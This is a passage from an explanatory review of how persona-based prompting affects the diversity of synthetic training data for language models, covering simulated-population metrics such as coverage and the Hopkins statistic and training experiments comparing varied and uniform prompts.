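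For some prompts, using more models adds little diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, and 90.2% compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3%. Time is an extreme case, because individual models varied less on it than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer's team tried.

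### Judges that discard good answers

Many developers use a model to score generated texts and keep the highest-scoring ones, which can remove variety that the prompts produced. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared these judgements with scores from language models acting as judges and from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

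Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because correlations weaken when the range of quality is narrow. But the drop is still a problem for a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. When several answers are about equally good, the judge's scores are a poor guide to which one people would prefer. If the judge consistently scores one kind of answer higher, the other kinds will disappear from the training data.

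## Measurements of simulated populations

When personas supply the opinions in a debate, the ratings in a preference data set or the user's side of a conversation, the training data should cover roughly the range of views found among real users. Reading the texts one at a time won't show whether they do. Suppose a developer generates comments from 200 invented residents on a planned cycle lane. A retired shopkeeper worries about parking but would accept a trial, and a young commuter welcomes the lane but suggests a trial first. Each comment suits its author, but if 190 of the 200 residents recommend a trial, the set is much narrower than opinion in a real town.

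In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "persona collapse" to mean that agents with distinct personas behave alike or fall into a few types. They looked for it mainly with questionnaires, because real people have answered the same questions.

### 1,144 invented people

The team drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. They discarded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent, leaving 1,144. They wanted to give the models unusual mixtures of attributes and see whether the models preserved that variety, so they did not try to match any real population.

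Each model answered as each persona in three tasks. It rated 44 statements from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5. It judged who was in the wrong in 131 moral dilemmas, also from 1 to 5, and wrote three self-introductions. The team had answers from 2,058 real people to compare with the questionnaire results, but no human data for the other two tasks.

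The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered ten models. A revised version covers eight, four of them trained for role-play, and changes some of the conclusions.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A person's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where people who gave similar answers are close together. The real people are scattered across this space, and the simulated people's answers define points in the same space.

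Coverage measures how much of the area occupied by real people in the park the simulated people reach. Each real person is the centre of a circle just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest real neighbours. Coverage is the share of these circles that contain at least one simulated person. If all the simulated people crowd around the fountain, most circles contain none of them, so coverage is low.

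Uniformity is how evenly the simulated people are spread over the area they occupy. The Hopkins statistic, H, measures it using two sets of distances. The first set is the distance from each of a number of random points in that area to the nearest simulated person. The second is the distance from each of the same number of simulated people to the nearest other one. H is the total of the first set divided by the total of both sets. If the people are scattered at random, H is about 0.5. If they are tightly clustered, so that the average distance in the first set is nine times that in the second, H is 0.9. If they are evenly spaced, as in a grid, H moves towards 0.

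Complexity is the number of independent directions in which neighbours differ. Simulated people standing along a winding path could enter most of the circles, but each would have neighbours only ahead and behind. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours along a path and quadruples it on an open lawn. This growth rate gives an estimate of the number of dimensions, 1 for the path and 2 for the lawn. On their project page, Xiao and colleagues describe the extreme case as 2,000 points along a line in a 44-dimensional space.

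The table gives the personality results and, in the last column, one result for the moral dilemmas. "Options used" is the effective number of points used on the five-point scale. It is 5 if all five points are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer.

| Population | Coverage | H | Complexity | Options used, personality | Options used, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
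| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
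| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 2.86 |

Seven of the eight simulated populations were more clustered than the real one and varied along about half as many dimensions or fewer. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, more than any other model, but its complexity was only 7.3. CoSER-Llama-8B answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality items.

MiniMax-M2-Her had no personas in 94% of the human neighbourhoods, although its H and complexity alone might suggest it was the best model. Random answering would produce much the same pattern, since it spreads points evenly in many dimensions regardless of the profile. The profile also seems to have had little influence on the model's self-introductions. Only 17% of the variation in their linguistic features came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between introductions by the same persona.

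Some of the clustering probably comes from the profiles. With three levels for each of five traits, there are only 243 (3⁵) possible personality descriptions, while real people vary continuously. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by giving Qwen3-32B the profiles of the same 2,058 people who had answered the questionnaire. When plotted, the model's answers still fell into separate clusters, but the plot uses t-SNE, which can exaggerate gaps.

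As the team increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage and complexity grew slowly and stayed far below the human values. The team concludes that banks the size of Persona Hub would not fix this shortfall. That extrapolates a long way from 1,100 personas, but it agrees with the limit from information theory described earlier, which is that if a model gives only a few types of answer, extra personas can't add more.

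### The same model on another task

The models' rankings changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on personality, used the widest range of answers on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but the narrowest range on the dilemmas. On 17 of the 131 dilemmas, it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas.

A model that ignores the persona and answers at random also gives a wide range of answers, so a wide range isn't necessarily a good sign. In every model, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers. The variety in CoSER-Llama-8B's answers to the dilemmas could therefore be mostly noise, although political ideology is only one of the 26 attributes.

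The weak effect of politics isn't necessarily a failure either. The prompt told the model to judge each dilemma as an "impartial, third-person observer", and many of the disputes may not divide people along political lines. Human answers to the same dilemmas would be needed to tell how large the effect should be.

### Attributes that disappear

The self-introductions show more directly which attributes a model uses. The team searched them for words that stated the assigned values. On average over the eight models, 89% of introductions stated the persona's gender, 86% the country, 57% the political ideology, 30% the age and 23% the social class. No model stated social class in more than 42% of its introductions.

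These are minimum figures, because a keyword search misses indirect references. A persona who mentions cleaning offices at night, for example, suggests their class without naming it. People also seldom state their class when they introduce themselves, so a low rate may be realistic. But if a developer wants training data that reflect differences in income and class, putting these attributes in the profile may not be enough.

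The introductions can also share a structure that measures of wording don't detect. Llama-3.1-8B varied its first sentences almost as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B did, but then usually followed the same eleven steps, from a greeting and basic facts through work, hardships and hobbies to a closing summary. Qwen3-30B-A3B moved or dropped such elements and built some introductions around a memory. A student model trained on Llama's introductions might learn only one way to structure a life story, even though the introductions describe many different lives.

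### Why faithful personas can become extreme

The paper's best-known finding is that the models that follow each profile most faithfully produce the most polarised populations. Fidelity is the rank correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the persona's questionnaire score for that trait. Polarisation is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the "high" and "low" groups divided by the typical spread within a group. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6, including Qwen3-32B, with a fidelity of 0.94 and a d of 13.7. Differences in personality between groups of people usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and a d of 2 is considered huge.

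The easiest way for a model to follow the persona instruction "extraversion: high" is to agree strongly with every statement about being outgoing. A real extravert might be talkative but have little energy, or be lively with friends and shy with strangers. A model that leaves out such exceptions can still rank its personas correctly on the trait, but the personas are caricatures.

Much of the link also follows from the definitions. Suppose that the three levels are equally common and that the scores at each level form a bell curve, with the curves equally wide and evenly spaced. At a d of 2, many "neutral" personas outscore "high" ones, and the rank correlation is only 0.64. It doesn't reach 0.9 until d is nearly 5, when the curves barely overlap. For the least faithful model, MiniMax-M2-Her, d is 1.1 and the calculation gives a fidelity of 0.41, the same value the team measured.

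Differences in score among personas with the same trait level also lower the rank correlation. It can't exceed 0.94 if no two personas have exactly the same score, and it can reach 1 only if all personas with the same level, such as "high", have the same score.

The human comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because ordinary human differences are measured between groups such as men and women, while the personas are grouped by the trait itself. If researchers divided real people into thirds by their extraversion scores, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4, assuming a bell curve. The five most faithful models still exaggerate the difference greatly, with values of 7.7 to 13.7. But the trade-off is partly a result of how the team measured fidelity, and it might not appear with a measure that also rewarded realistic differences within each level.

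The April version called these populations stereotyped, but the revision calls them polarised. "Polarised" is more accurate because the personas differ too much on the traits named in their profiles, yet their politics hardly affects their moral judgements.

Training models for role-play reduced their coverage of the human personality space. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version further trained on literary characters. In a second series based on Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning on personas and to 0.38 in HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. However, HER-32B used more of the answer scale than the original model, and its complexity was slightly higher.

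### Richer profiles, closer together

Adding attributes to a persona may achieve little if models drop many of them. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that it can even bring personas closer together. The researchers started with only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. For each persona, a model answered a fixed set of questions on matters such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) into one vector per persona and measured the distances between the vectors.

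| Model | Average distance, age and gender only | Average distance, all five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | 14.38 | 5.90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, instruction-tuned | 14.19 | 6.43 |

The distances shrank by a larger percentage in the instruction-tuned models, mainly because tuning had pushed the age-and-gender personas further apart to begin with. With all five attributes, the tuned models separated the personas about as well as the base models did. The larger percentage is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that alignment training makes the collapse worse.

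Description length alone does not explain the contraction. Expanding the description from 15 tokens to about 2,050 with the attributes fixed changed the distances little and in no consistent direction. Personas from existing banks were also close together. In the tuned Qwen-72B, the average distance was 6.84 for Persona Hub and 5.25 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas.

These distances are only indirect evidence about training data, because personas with similar activations may still produce different texts, and personas with distant activations may differ mostly in tone. Simple personas also did better in the tests of behaviour, which are more informative. One test averaged the predictions of a group of personas about whether a company's tweet would get high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and gender were right 61% to 62% of the time in fashion, airlines and technology. Personas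 with detailed profiles of each brand's ideal customers were right 47% to 54% of the time, about as often as the model with no persona. For predicting clicks on marketing emails, accuracy was 70% with age and gender, 59% with detailed profiles that GPT-5.2 had generated, and 50% with no persona.

This result is evidence that a longer profile isn't always more realistic. It doesn't show that simple personas write more varied texts, because their average can be accurate even if they all agree. The audience for a tweet may also be much broader than the brand's ideal customers, so the detailed profiles may have described the wrong people.

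The team tested variety among groups more directly with political opinions, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites. They chose pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real life and checked whether the pairs with the most disagreement also disagreed most in the simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, so the models did not reproduce the pattern. Choosing only pairs with strong disagreement narrows the range of the human figures. This weakens any correlation, so the true match may be somewhat better.

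The choice of attributes in a profile seemed to matter more than their number. Education worked well in personas for political opinions, and gender worked well in personas for moral dilemmas, but combinations of political identity and income often worked badly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched for the combinations that performed best. Their results differed between models, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each new generator and task.

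DeepPersona, by contrast, reported that detailed profiles made simulated citizens' answers to the World Values Survey closer to those of real people. The two results are compatible if detail helps only when it is relevant to the question. Religion, for example, might help predict answers to a survey of values but not clicks on an email.

### When a model writes the profile

Most large banks use a language model to write at least part of each profile, and its habits can skew the population before anyone asks a question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas from six open models. They compared four types of profile, each with more model-written content than the one before:

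- Census facts only, such as age, sex, race and state, with no language model involved.
- The same facts, plus attributes such as education and occupation that a model chose from fixed lists.
- All of these, plus attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences in the model's own words.
- A free description that the model wrote from the census facts.

The researchers simulated the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 with 1,000 personas of each type for every American state. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. The simulated voters moved to the left as the share of model-written content grew. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free-form descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democrats won every state. The leftward shift also appeared for the earlier elections, although their results were probably in the training data.

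The team then had each model simulate voters from profiles written by the other models. The same drift appeared, so it wasn't limited to models using their own profiles. However, not all models lean the same way. Yi-34B favoured the Republicans in a simulation of the 2020 election.

The shift extended beyond politics. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, to value the liberal arts above science and engineering, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The team had no human answers to these questions, so they could not tell which version of the simulated population was more accurate. They did compare simulated answers with real ones for 500 questions from Pew surveys, and the match again depended on how the profiles had been generated.

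A possible cause is that the profiles became more positive and subjective as the models were given more freedom. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the free-form descriptions, while hardship and bad experiences were largely missing. A generator that uses these profiles to write complaints to a landlord may overrepresent tenants who are proud of their neighbourhood and include too few who can't pay the rent.

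The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of who wrote the details from the effect of how many there were. A stronger test would compare the model-written descriptions with equally long descriptions of real people. Still, the result suggests that opinions simulated with persona banks such as Nemotron-Personas may be skewed even if the personas' ages and occupations match the census.

### Personas that fade in conversation

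The persona's influence can also weaken within a single text. *Persistent Personas* (2026) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models followed their personas less closely as the conversations went on, especially when there was a task to complete, and their replies became more like those they gave without a persona. Later turns in long simulated conversations may therefore vary less between personas than early ones, and checking only the first few turns would miss this.

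### Choosing a population for its spread

All these results concern personas written or drawn one at a time. In *Persona Generators*, published in February 2026, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google instead optimise the whole set. They define a persona generator as a program that turns a short description of a setting into a population of personas. Over hundreds of rounds, a language model rewrites the program's code, and the search favours versions whose personas cover a wider range of opinions and preferences.

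In a census-based bank such as NVIDIA's, a rare combination of views should stay rare, whereas Paglieri and colleagues try to include every plausible combination, however uncommon. Their populations suit a developer who wants to train or test an assistant on unusual users, but can't be used to estimate how many people hold a view.

They tested the finished programs on settings not used in the optimisation. The programs outperformed existing ways of generating personas on six measures of diversity, and produced combinations of traits that language models rarely generate by default.

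This work shows that the choice of personas can widen a simulated population, which is a good reply to the claim that persona collapse is unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues cite it but distinguish the problem of a persona set that is too uniform from that of a model that behaves too uniformly even with a varied set. Their own personas were random combinations of 26 attributes, and the answers still clustered. Selecting personas by the answers they produce addresses both problems, but only for the opinions and preferences that the search measures. Success on those measures is not evidence that the personas' stories or conversations will be equally varied, or that a student model would learn more from them.

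### From questionnaires to maths problems

When a model fills in a questionnaire, it answers as the persona and has only a few responses to choose from, so two very different personas will often give the same one. When the model is asked for a maths problem, the persona is the person asking, and the model can write almost anything. Two personas who both answer "3" to every statement about sociability might still get different problems, such as one about drug doses and one about roof angles. Two personas with opposite politics could also get the same problem.

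The reversals between tasks are another reason not to generalise. If a model's variety on a personality test doesn't predict its variety on moral dilemmas, which use the same personas and a similar five-point scale, it is unlikely to predict the variety of its maths problems or user requests. To measure that, a developer would have to compare the methods used in the problems, or the tasks the simulated users request.

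## Training experiments: do students learn more from varied prompts?

To test directly whether a student model learns more from varied prompts, a developer can train two copies of it on data sets that differ only in the variety of their prompts, then give both the same exam. Measuring how varied the problems are isn't enough. In practice, other things usually change too. Larger persona banks tend to come with more examples, and a persona such as a chemical kinetics researcher makes a problem harder as well as different. Newer data sets also often have answers from a better teacher, the model whose answers the student copies. Some experiments change the teacher on purpose, so they can't isolate the effect of the prompts. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), for example, compares data from one source model with data from several.

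### A million maths problems and no comparison

In 2024, Ge and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with persona-based data. They held back 20,000 of their 1.09 million maths problems for testing and trained Qwen2-7B on the other 1.07 million. The trained model solved 64.9% of the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set, about as many as a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo (64.5%). Qwen's own finished version of the 7B model scored 49.6%, though its answers may have been marked differently.

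The student clearly learned a good deal from the data, which the team generated without using any MATH problems. But the team didn't train a comparable student on problems written without personas, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the personas. GPT-4o, which wrote the solutions, scored 76.6% on MATH, and a million of its worked solutions might have helped the student almost as much even if the problems had been less varied.

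Accuracy rose as the team trained on more problems. Each added problem also came with a new persona, so the gain could have come from more problems, more personas, or both.

The student did even better on the held-back problems, scoring 79.4% on the 11,600 for which at least two of three model-written solutions agreed. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model ten times its size, scored 77.2%. Ge and colleagues say this result is for reference only, because the student had trained on problems of the same kind and some of the reference answers may be wrong.

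### Thirty thousand hard questions

Yin and colleagues built PiKa to test whether a small set of difficult instructions could replace a large set of easy ones. They trained Llama-3-8B-Base on PiKa's 30,000 examples and used two benchmarks to compare it with the same model trained on nine public data sets. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the student's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard similarly compares the student's answers to 500 difficult requests with those of an early GPT-4.

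| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, rerun with Llama 3 | 100,000 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 652,000 | 14.8% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | 24.1% | 28.6% | 23.9% |
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.8% | 30.6% | 33.5% |
| Meta's own finished version | over 10 million | 28.4% | 27.9% | 24.5% |

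Magpie-Pro and its sister set beat all the older sets in this comparison, and the student trained on Magpie-Pro came close to Meta's own finished version of the model. Magpie uses no personas, so a developer can evidently produce good training data without a persona bank.

PiKa did even better with a tenth as many examples as Magpie-Pro, so quantity can't explain its lead. The lead might come from the teacher model, since GPT-4o wrote PiKa's answers and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote Magpie-Pro's. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4o write several answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. GPT-4o was the main judge too, and it may score answers in its own style higher. But PiKa's length-controlled lead remained when GPT-5 was the judge (19.3% to 9.5%).

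The gain was also confined to chat. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the PiKa student averaged 63.5% and the Magpie-Pro student 63.2%.

### What happened without the personas

The team also trained a student on the version of PiKa made without personas. They compared sets of 10,000 examples, again using GPT-4o's difficulty ratings out of 10. The Magpie-Pro scores below are well under its scores for all 300,000 examples, so they presumably come from a subset of similar size.

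| Data set | Difficulty | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personas | 7.39 | 31.0% | 30.3% |
| With personas, rewritten to be easier | 3.64 | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| With personas, rewritten to be easier again | 2.91 | 21.9% | 15.0% |
| Without personas | 3.11 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| With personas, answers by Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 7.39 | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| Magpie-Pro | 2.65 | 15.4% | 16.9% |

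Removing the personas more than halved the length-controlled win rate. It also made the instructions much easier and nearly eliminated their variety. The average distance from an instruction to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.497 to 0.023. For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.9997, so most instructions in the set without personas must have been near-copies. This is to be expected when a single prompt is sent ten thousand times, and almost any method of varying the prompt would probably have done better.

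The easier versions help separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety, because they were rewritten under an instruction to keep the topic. The easiest version was about as difficult as the set without personas, but its length-controlled win rate was 8 points higher. That rate varied by less than 1 point across three different samples of the original data, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On the plain win rate, however, the easiest version was slightly worse than the set without personas. Variety therefore seems to have improved only the length-controlled win rate, whereas difficulty improved both.

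The result for Llama-3-70B-Instruct is the least favorable to personas. When that model answered PiKa's prompts, the student did no better than one trained on Magpie-Pro, whose answers came from the same model. Yin and colleagues think the weaker teacher couldn't answer such hard questions well. GPT-4o rated the quality of Llama's answers at 7.01 out of 10 and its own at 9.57. If so, hard prompts are worth using only when the teacher can answer them.

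The same problem complicates the evidence for other well-known recipes. Evol-Instruct mostly makes instructions harder, so its students get examples that are both harder and more varied. Tülu 3 combines persona-written examples for particular skills with many other kinds of data. Removing the persona-written maths problems would also reduce maths practice, so a lower maths score wouldn't show that the personas mattered. A fair test would replace those problems with the same number written without personas.

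### When the examples already vary

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) came closer to that test in *Prismatic Synthesis*. They generated 100,000 maths problems, each by showing a model five randomly drawn example problems and asking for a new one, and another 100,000 by adding a persona from Persona Hub to a similar prompt. They then drew five subsets of each collection at each of several sizes, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each subset, and averaged the results over seven maths benchmarks.

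With fewer than 5,000 problems, the students trained on persona-based data did better. Their lead disappeared as the data sets grew, and students trained with either method stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Personas therefore made small data sets more useful but didn't improve the best performance students could reach with large ones.

This result seems to contradict PiKa's, perhaps because the two baselines were very different. Without personas, PiKa's prompts varied little, and the resulting instructions were nearly identical. In Jung and colleagues' baseline, every prompt had its own random set of five examples. Personas may help a great deal when they are the only source of variety, but much less when the examples already vary.

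The comparison isn't perfect, because one prompt asked for a problem "similar or harder" than the examples and the other for a "challenging" one. Both prompts also told the model to stay close to the examples, which limits what a persona can change. Ge and colleagues gave their generator no examples, so personas may have had more influence on their problems.

### Many personas or many example problems

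Jung and colleagues also compared the effect of varying the example problems with that of varying the personas. They built two sets of 100,000 problems, one from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas and the other from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, and trained students on subsets of each.

| Data set | Student's score, 10,000 problems | Student's score, 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
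| Many example problems, few personas | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| Few example problems, many personas | 38.2 | 42.1 |

The set with many personas did much worse, even though its embeddings were slightly more varied. As with the round-table problem described earlier, a new topic can change a problem's embedding without changing the mathematics, and a student probably learns little from repeating the same mathematics.

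The experiment changed the number of example problems and the number of personas at the same time, so we can't tell from it whether extra personas help when the number of examples stays the same. It does show that 10,000 personas didn't make up for having only 100 example problems.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) varied only the number of example problems. The researchers made synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using as few as one of its training problems or as many as all of them as examples. They then trained a small Llama model on each version, and the students' accuracy correlated with the diversity of the data. Starting from a single problem is an extreme case, but the result agrees with Jung and colleagues' finding that variety in the underlying mathematics matters.

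### Measuring what an example would teach

Jung and colleagues proposed another measure, G-Vendi, because a measure based on embeddings gave the worse of the two data sets a higher score. G-Vendi uses each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move a model's parameters. Examples with similar gradients have similar effects on the student, even if their topics differ.

The team computed the gradients with a small model, scaled each to length 1 and compressed it to 1,024 numbers. They took the dot product of every pair of gradients and divided it by the number of examples, which gives a square table of numbers. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, add up to 1 and show how much of the data lies along each independent direction. The score is

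G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

This score is the effective number of different examples. If four examples have unrelated gradients, each eigenvalue is 1/4 and the score is 4. If three have the same gradient and the fourth has an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4 and the score is about 1.8. If all four have the same gradient, the score is 1.

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million maths problems with one model and one procedure. They drew subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 problems, deliberately making some more varied than others, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each. They ran similar tests on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and trained more than 300 models across the two tasks.

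For subsets of 100,000 maths problems, G-Vendi diversity scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the students' performance on seven benchmarks that differed from the original examples. The correlation was 0.75 for the best embedding measure and 0.74 for the variety of two-word sequences. Students trained on some varied subsets of 10,000 problems did better than students trained on less varied subsets of 100,000.

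Variety mattered less on tests that resembled the training data. On the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the datasets that supplied the original examples, subset size had more influence than variety. Very low variety still hurt results, but increasing it beyond a modest level didn't reliably help. A developer who knows exactly what users will ask may therefore gain less from variety than one preparing a student model for unfamiliar requests.

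These experiments control for the amount of data and the teacher's quality better than most, but they don't control for difficulty. The subsets also differed in how predictable their text was to a small language model, and students trained on the more predictable subsets tended to do better. Some of the apparent effect of variety could therefore come from other properties of the chosen problems. Because the team selected the subsets from finished data, the results also don't show which prompts would have produced the variety.

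Jung and colleagues used the same idea to build a data set. A program groups the existing problems by gradient, a model writes new ones, and the program keeps only those that fall into the smaller groups. Students kept improving with up to a million of these problems, well past the point where personas and plain examples had stopped helping. Much of the variety comes from this selection, so the prompts need not be as varied.

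### Wider topics or harder questions?

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) studied a form of seeded variation in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*. In their system, Simula, a model breaks a subject into a tree of topics, and a program draws topics from the tree for each prompt. A prompt for a story might specify only a domestic cat if the tree is shallow, or a British shorthair if it is deep.

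Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the data and Gemma 3 4B was always the student. The team trained each version ten times at each size, so chance is less of a problem here than in most of these experiments. They compared a baseline that used only the top level of the tree with three other versions:

- One drew topics from every level of the tree, which widened the range of topics.
- One kept to the top level but wrote several different prompts for each combination of topics, and made half of them more complex.
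- One did both.

The effect of widening the range of topics depended on the subject. On law exams, widening it alone did no better than the baseline. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the version limited to top-level topics stopped improving sooner than the versions with a wider range. That version was also much weaker at classifying software weaknesses when the data set was small. Doing both improved performance on every subject and at every data set size.

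The version that did both also had more complex prompts, so its success doesn't show that variety alone helps. The comparison between shallow and deep trees isolates variety better, but specific topics can be harder than general ones, and the team found that the deeper trees changed the complexity of the data.

To test complexity separately, Davidson and colleagues compared the simplest 40% and the most complex 40% of the examples within each topic, which kept the topics, the teacher and the number of examples the same. On GSM8K, with 64,000 examples, accuracy was 10% higher with the complex data than with the simple data. On the law exams, the student improved with more data only when the data was simple. They think this is because the teacher, Gemini, got only 57% of the law questions right, so many of its answers to complex questions were probably wrong. The same problem may explain why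 PiKa's student did badly with Llama's answers.

The teacher's own ability also limits how much a student gains from more data. In the task about software weaknesses, the student improved from 40% to 65% and then levelled off at around 128,000 examples. Gemini, the teacher, scored 70%, so the student had little left to learn from it. A similar plateau in another experiment wouldn't necessarily mean that new prompts had stopped adding variety.

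Varied data can also cost more to produce. The baseline needed as few as one-fifth as many model calls per example, so the same generation budget would have paid for up to five times as much baseline data. Davidson and colleagues argue that the smaller, better set still saves money overall because training costs more than generation.

### More answers to the same problem

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) tested whether students learn more when developers keep the same prompts but collect more answers to each. It used 8,739 maths problems that a teacher had solved at least once in eight attempts. The researchers trained some students on one correct answer to each problem and others on all 57,380 correct answers. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems.

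| Student | One answer per problem | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.0% | 23.2% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 48.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 74.9% |

With more than six times as much data, two students did slightly worse, two did slightly better, and only Gemma-2-2B improved clearly. More variety within a prompt did little for most of these students. The experiment didn't include new problems, so it can't show whether variety between prompts would have helped more.

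Texts written together may be more useful for training than texts written separately. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one text at a time with requests for twenty at once, using the texts to train programs that classify written requirements. Asking for twenty made the texts less repetitive and raised the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 6 to 43.8 points. This fits the earlier maths experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which students learned more from problems that the generator had written in lists. Here too, the change in prompting may have affected the difficulty or quality of the texts as well as their variety.

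Variety can also make the data less like the student's real task. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) controlled the diversity of model-written data at several sizes. More diverse data could improve a student, but even highly diverse data made it worse if it differed too much from the real examples. Moderately diverse data helped when real labelled examples were scarce, provided it resembled them.

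### Changing only how the user writes

In the experiments so far, varying the prompt usually changed what the student had to do. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tried to keep the request the same and vary only the user's writing style. They took existing conversations and had a model rewrite the user's messages in the style of an invented persona. Each persona had a detailed profile of typing habits, such as capitals, abbreviations and emoji.

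Ordinary short persona profiles, in the format of Persona Hub, barely affected the style of rewritten messages. A judge model found the persona's style in 5.5% of 800 messages, compared with 3.1% when there was no persona. With PersonaFactory's much longer profiles, it found the style in 69.2%. Under a strict check, about three in four rewritten messages kept exactly the same request as the original, and most of the rest kept its core.

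The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus, on four versions of the same conversations:

| | Original answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original user messages** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Restyled user messages** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

This design separates the effect of new answers from the effect of restyled messages. Restyling the messages while keeping the old answers made the student worse at following instructions, possibly because an answer written for a tidy, formal question no longer fits a hurried message in lower case.

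On every capability benchmark except GSM8K, the student trained on both restyled messages and new answers did about as well as one trained on the original conversations. When judges compared equally long replies to real users' prompts, they preferred the first student's, and that student also adapted its style more to the user. Keeping only the conversations whose rewritten messages passed the strict check didn't change these results.

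A wider range of user styles therefore affected the way the student replied more than its abilities. This is useful to developers who want an assistant to cope with many kinds of users, much as NVIDIA's reworded prompts were meant to keep a model's accuracy stable. It isn't evidence that such variety improves reasoning. The model that wrote the new answers was also given each persona's full profile, which the stored conversations left out, so part of the benefit may come from better-informed answers.

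### Which designs can show that variety helps?

The ideal experiment would use the same generator, teacher and number of examples for every student, match the difficulty of the prompts, and vary only their range. It would also repeat the training several times and test the students on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. From strongest to weakest, the designs they used are:

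1. **Matched data sets with different prompts.** This design can show that a particular way of varying prompts causes an improvement. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of shallow and deep topic trees comes closest, with mixed results. Jung and colleagues' comparison of prompts with and without personas is the most relevant to persona banks, and its advantage for personas vanished in larger data sets. Doan and colleagues' four versions are also well matched, but they concern the user's style. In all three, some difference in difficulty or content may remain.
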